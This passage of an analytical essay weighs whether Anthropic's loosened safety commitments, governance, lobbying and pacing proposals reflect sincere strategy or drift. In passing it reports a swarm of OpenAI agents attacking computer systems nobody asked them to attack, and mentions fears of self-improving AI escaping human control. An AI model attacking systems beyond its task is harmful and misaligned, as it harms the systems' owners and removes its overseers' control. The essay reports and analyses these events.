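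The same reasoning can justify every later retreat. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Two months later, OpenAI's principles omitted its own pledge to stop competing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic was discarding a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

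The timing also counts against Anthropic. By October 2026 it was telling investors that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic had promised to stop, but it gave up that promise about eight months before it expected to reach one of the stages the policy was written for.

### Who controls the company

Its founders knew that investors could pull a company away from its purpose, and they designed Anthropic's structure to prevent this. Fortune described the structure when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. A single share, held by the seven founders through a holding company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain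 in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

The people who bought shares in November therefore have almost no say. This spares Anthropic one of the pressures that Compartamos faced after its share sale. But it also makes the founders very hard to challenge or remove, even if their own aims drift.

That makes the trustees important. Critics have questioned whether directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss Amodei, because an agreement with investors that might limit their powers was not public. Even if the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, they could face the same trouble as the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. The trustees could demonstrate their power only by overruling the founders on something the founders badly wanted.

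Investors without voting rights can also influence a company. When Anthropic considered taking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei told staff that the prospect of further investment could give such investors "some soft power". He thought Anthropic should take money that came without conditions and hold firm if investors asked for anything beyond that. He had earlier written that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI, and he expected people to call the decision hypocritical.

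Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. A founder with $10 billion of shares would keep $2 billion. If the founders keep their word, this is strong evidence against simple greed, but only weak evidence about whether they want influence, because they can give the shares away without losing their 50.1 per cent of the vote, and charities will have reason to please them.

### The case against Anthropic

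The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They call on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

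More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including psychologist Steven Pinker, economist Oliver Hart, MIRI president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories disagreed about most things but all feared a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This fear closely resembles Yudkowsky's account of the revolutionary.

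The evidence that Anthropic is racing is strong. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's own disclosure that Claude writes over 90 per cent of its code, and a METR report suggesting that AI had nearly doubled the pace of development there. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces" by warning the public about self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports.

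The signatories' evidence about motives is weaker. Some of them run or helped found other AI companies, and their fears differ. Soares thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, while an advocate of open-source AI may worry more that Anthropic's preferred laws would restrict everyone else. A thousand signatures show that distrust is widespread, but each one isn't independent evidence of what Amodei wants.

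Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September 2026 and probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

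Coxon described people who kept racing because of beliefs they had held since they arrived, not because power had corrupted them.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving would deprive the companies of skilled people and some respectability, but OpenAI's departures suggest that the remaining staff would be less inclined to object. Anthropic's dependence on staff who care about safety may be one of the stronger checks on it. According to critics in the effective altruism movement, its leaders softened their opposition to a California safety bill in 2024 after employees protested.

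The same critics have compiled long lists of conduct that a race to the top does not explain. For example, Anthropic had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had agreed to this. It changed course in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the practice public. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said that some of the agreements had been unclear. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had been very explicit. Keeping former staff quiet does nothing to raise standards at other companies, so ordinary corporate self-protection is the more likely explanation.

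### Laws that would bind Anthropic too

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required large AI developers to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over inadequate plans. Anthropic objected to penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent, arguing that the field was too young for anyone to know the best practices. By the critics' count, legislators met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part. Anthropic then wrote about the bill with some approval but did not formally support it.

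Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic asked for much more. It proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models and impose fines tied to a developer's global revenue, which would rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. They would apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups, the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to crush small competitors.

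Amodei has said that safety advocates earlier asked for modest measures, such as transparency, because few politicians would have accepted more at the time. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic tried to narrow a stronger bill that California's legislators were already considering.

A draft bill that leaked in October 2026 revived the suspicion. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

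By then Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with China. In November he added principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

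Without such a law, Anthropic will observe the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, as he imagines it might, the waits would total 12 weeks. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

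A company that asks everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but offers to wait only 14 days on its own, may be entirely sincere, because it would lose the lead it hopes will let it influence the others if it waited a long time alone. But a company that cared only about its lead would make the same offer.

### Claude's constitution and a reluctant recruit

Claude's constitution describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Among the worst outcomes, it lists a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself". Few companies name themselves as a possible threat to the world. If the training works, Claude would refuse to help even Anthropic's own staff seize power this way.

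Anthropic also writes the constitution and trains the model, so leaders who had drifted could change both. One critic has raised a separate concern that an organisation strong enough to stop every attempt to take over the world might already have taken it over. This concern is one reason Anthropic's definition depends on whether a seizure of power is illegitimate, and why it matters who decides that.

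Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about power-seeking AI is now standard, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help write this document. In a post announcing the move, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said Anthropic might play a part. He also wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence yet.

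He gave several reasons for joining anyway. He thought Claude's character could matter a great deal as AI systems grow more capable, and that his training in philosophy suited him to the work. He also thought frontier companies could do things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in testing and providing credible evidence of danger. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He was less sure than he would have liked that the company did more good than harm, but he thought his own work could be worthwhile either way.

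Carlsmith also planned for the possibility that the job would change him. He had already published his main views on AI, so readers can compare them with what he says later. He intended to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see its shares fall. He secured the right to write without approval about anything except his work there. He would not promise to resist his new colleagues' opinions, since they might be right.

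These precautions work better against financial incentives than against a slow change of outlook, because he will be judging for himself whether his new opinions are better than his old ones. He also wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and that he wished he were more confident that it would do so. A reader asked him which conditions would make that the right choice. If Anthropic answered before those conditions arose, outsiders could hold it to its answer.

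### Telling strategy from drift

The idea that the founders changed is the hardest of the four explanations to support. Amodei's fears appear in the public record from 2013 and his wish to lead from 2019, and both are still visible in 2026. If power makes people more optimistic about danger, he should have grown less worried as Anthropic grew. In July 2025 he did say that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that his company would be unable to control its technology, but 14 months later he was calling for a slowdown. The disputed promise about the frontier is the most likely exception. If Branwen understood him correctly, Amodei thought in 2022 that it was wrong to lead with public releases, and had changed his mind by 2024.

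Selection probably did more. The founders left OpenAI believing that they would be better stewards of AI, and they hired people who agreed. According to Hao, Amodei often said "unlike Sam" in company meetings. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026), a former employee, argues that the result is an organisation that gathers power in any way that does not make it look bad. He writes that the company makes serious sacrifices to live up to its story, and he does not accuse his former colleagues of pretending. He argues that thousands of people can coordinate only around a very simple idea, and that "we are the good guys" is easier to share than a judgement about what would actually be good. This is one man's interpretation, but if he is right, the organisation could drift while most of its members stayed sincere.

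The disclosure explanation also fits, since owning a company let Amodei act on the view he had urged at OpenAI. But incentives best explain the change of February 2026, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Calvin also lists $500 billion in deals for computing power, and a company with such large bills cannot easily stop selling new models.

Most of the facts that people argue about fit either a sincere strategy or drift:

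| What Anthropic or its founders did | If they still mainly want safety | If they now mainly want to win |
|---|---|---|
| Built some of the most capable models | A leader can raise everyone's standards | Leading has become the goal |
| Dropped the promise to pause alone | A lone pause would help careless rivals | The promise had become too expensive |
| Asked for laws that bind every company | Only shared rules can slow the race | Shared rules would protect their lead |
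| Pledged 80 per cent of their equity | They never wanted the money | They wanted influence, and they keep the votes |

Sacrifices that rivals do not share are better evidence. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed several from the previous year, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to the powerful model Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He pointed out that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced it to make several of these sacrifices. Even so, a company that only wanted to win would probably have made fewer of them.

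The way Anthropic revises its promises can also help show whether it is following a strategy or has drifted. A company following a strategy would change a promise when the world changed and say so, while one that had drifted would be more likely to change it quietly, just before it became inconvenient. Anthropic argued publicly for the change of February 2026, which fits strategy better. The change to its security rules a week before a launch and the commitments it dropped without notice fit drift or commercial pressure better.

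Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company could make that claim checkable by publishing the test results that would persuade it and letting the evaluators now working inside the company announce when it had reached them. Congress may provide another way to check. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as Stanton noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and may take up a bill on AI safety. If a version of the bill would delay Anthropic's next model more than OpenAI's, the requests Anthropic's lobbyists made in private would be better evidence of the company's aims than anything its founders have published.
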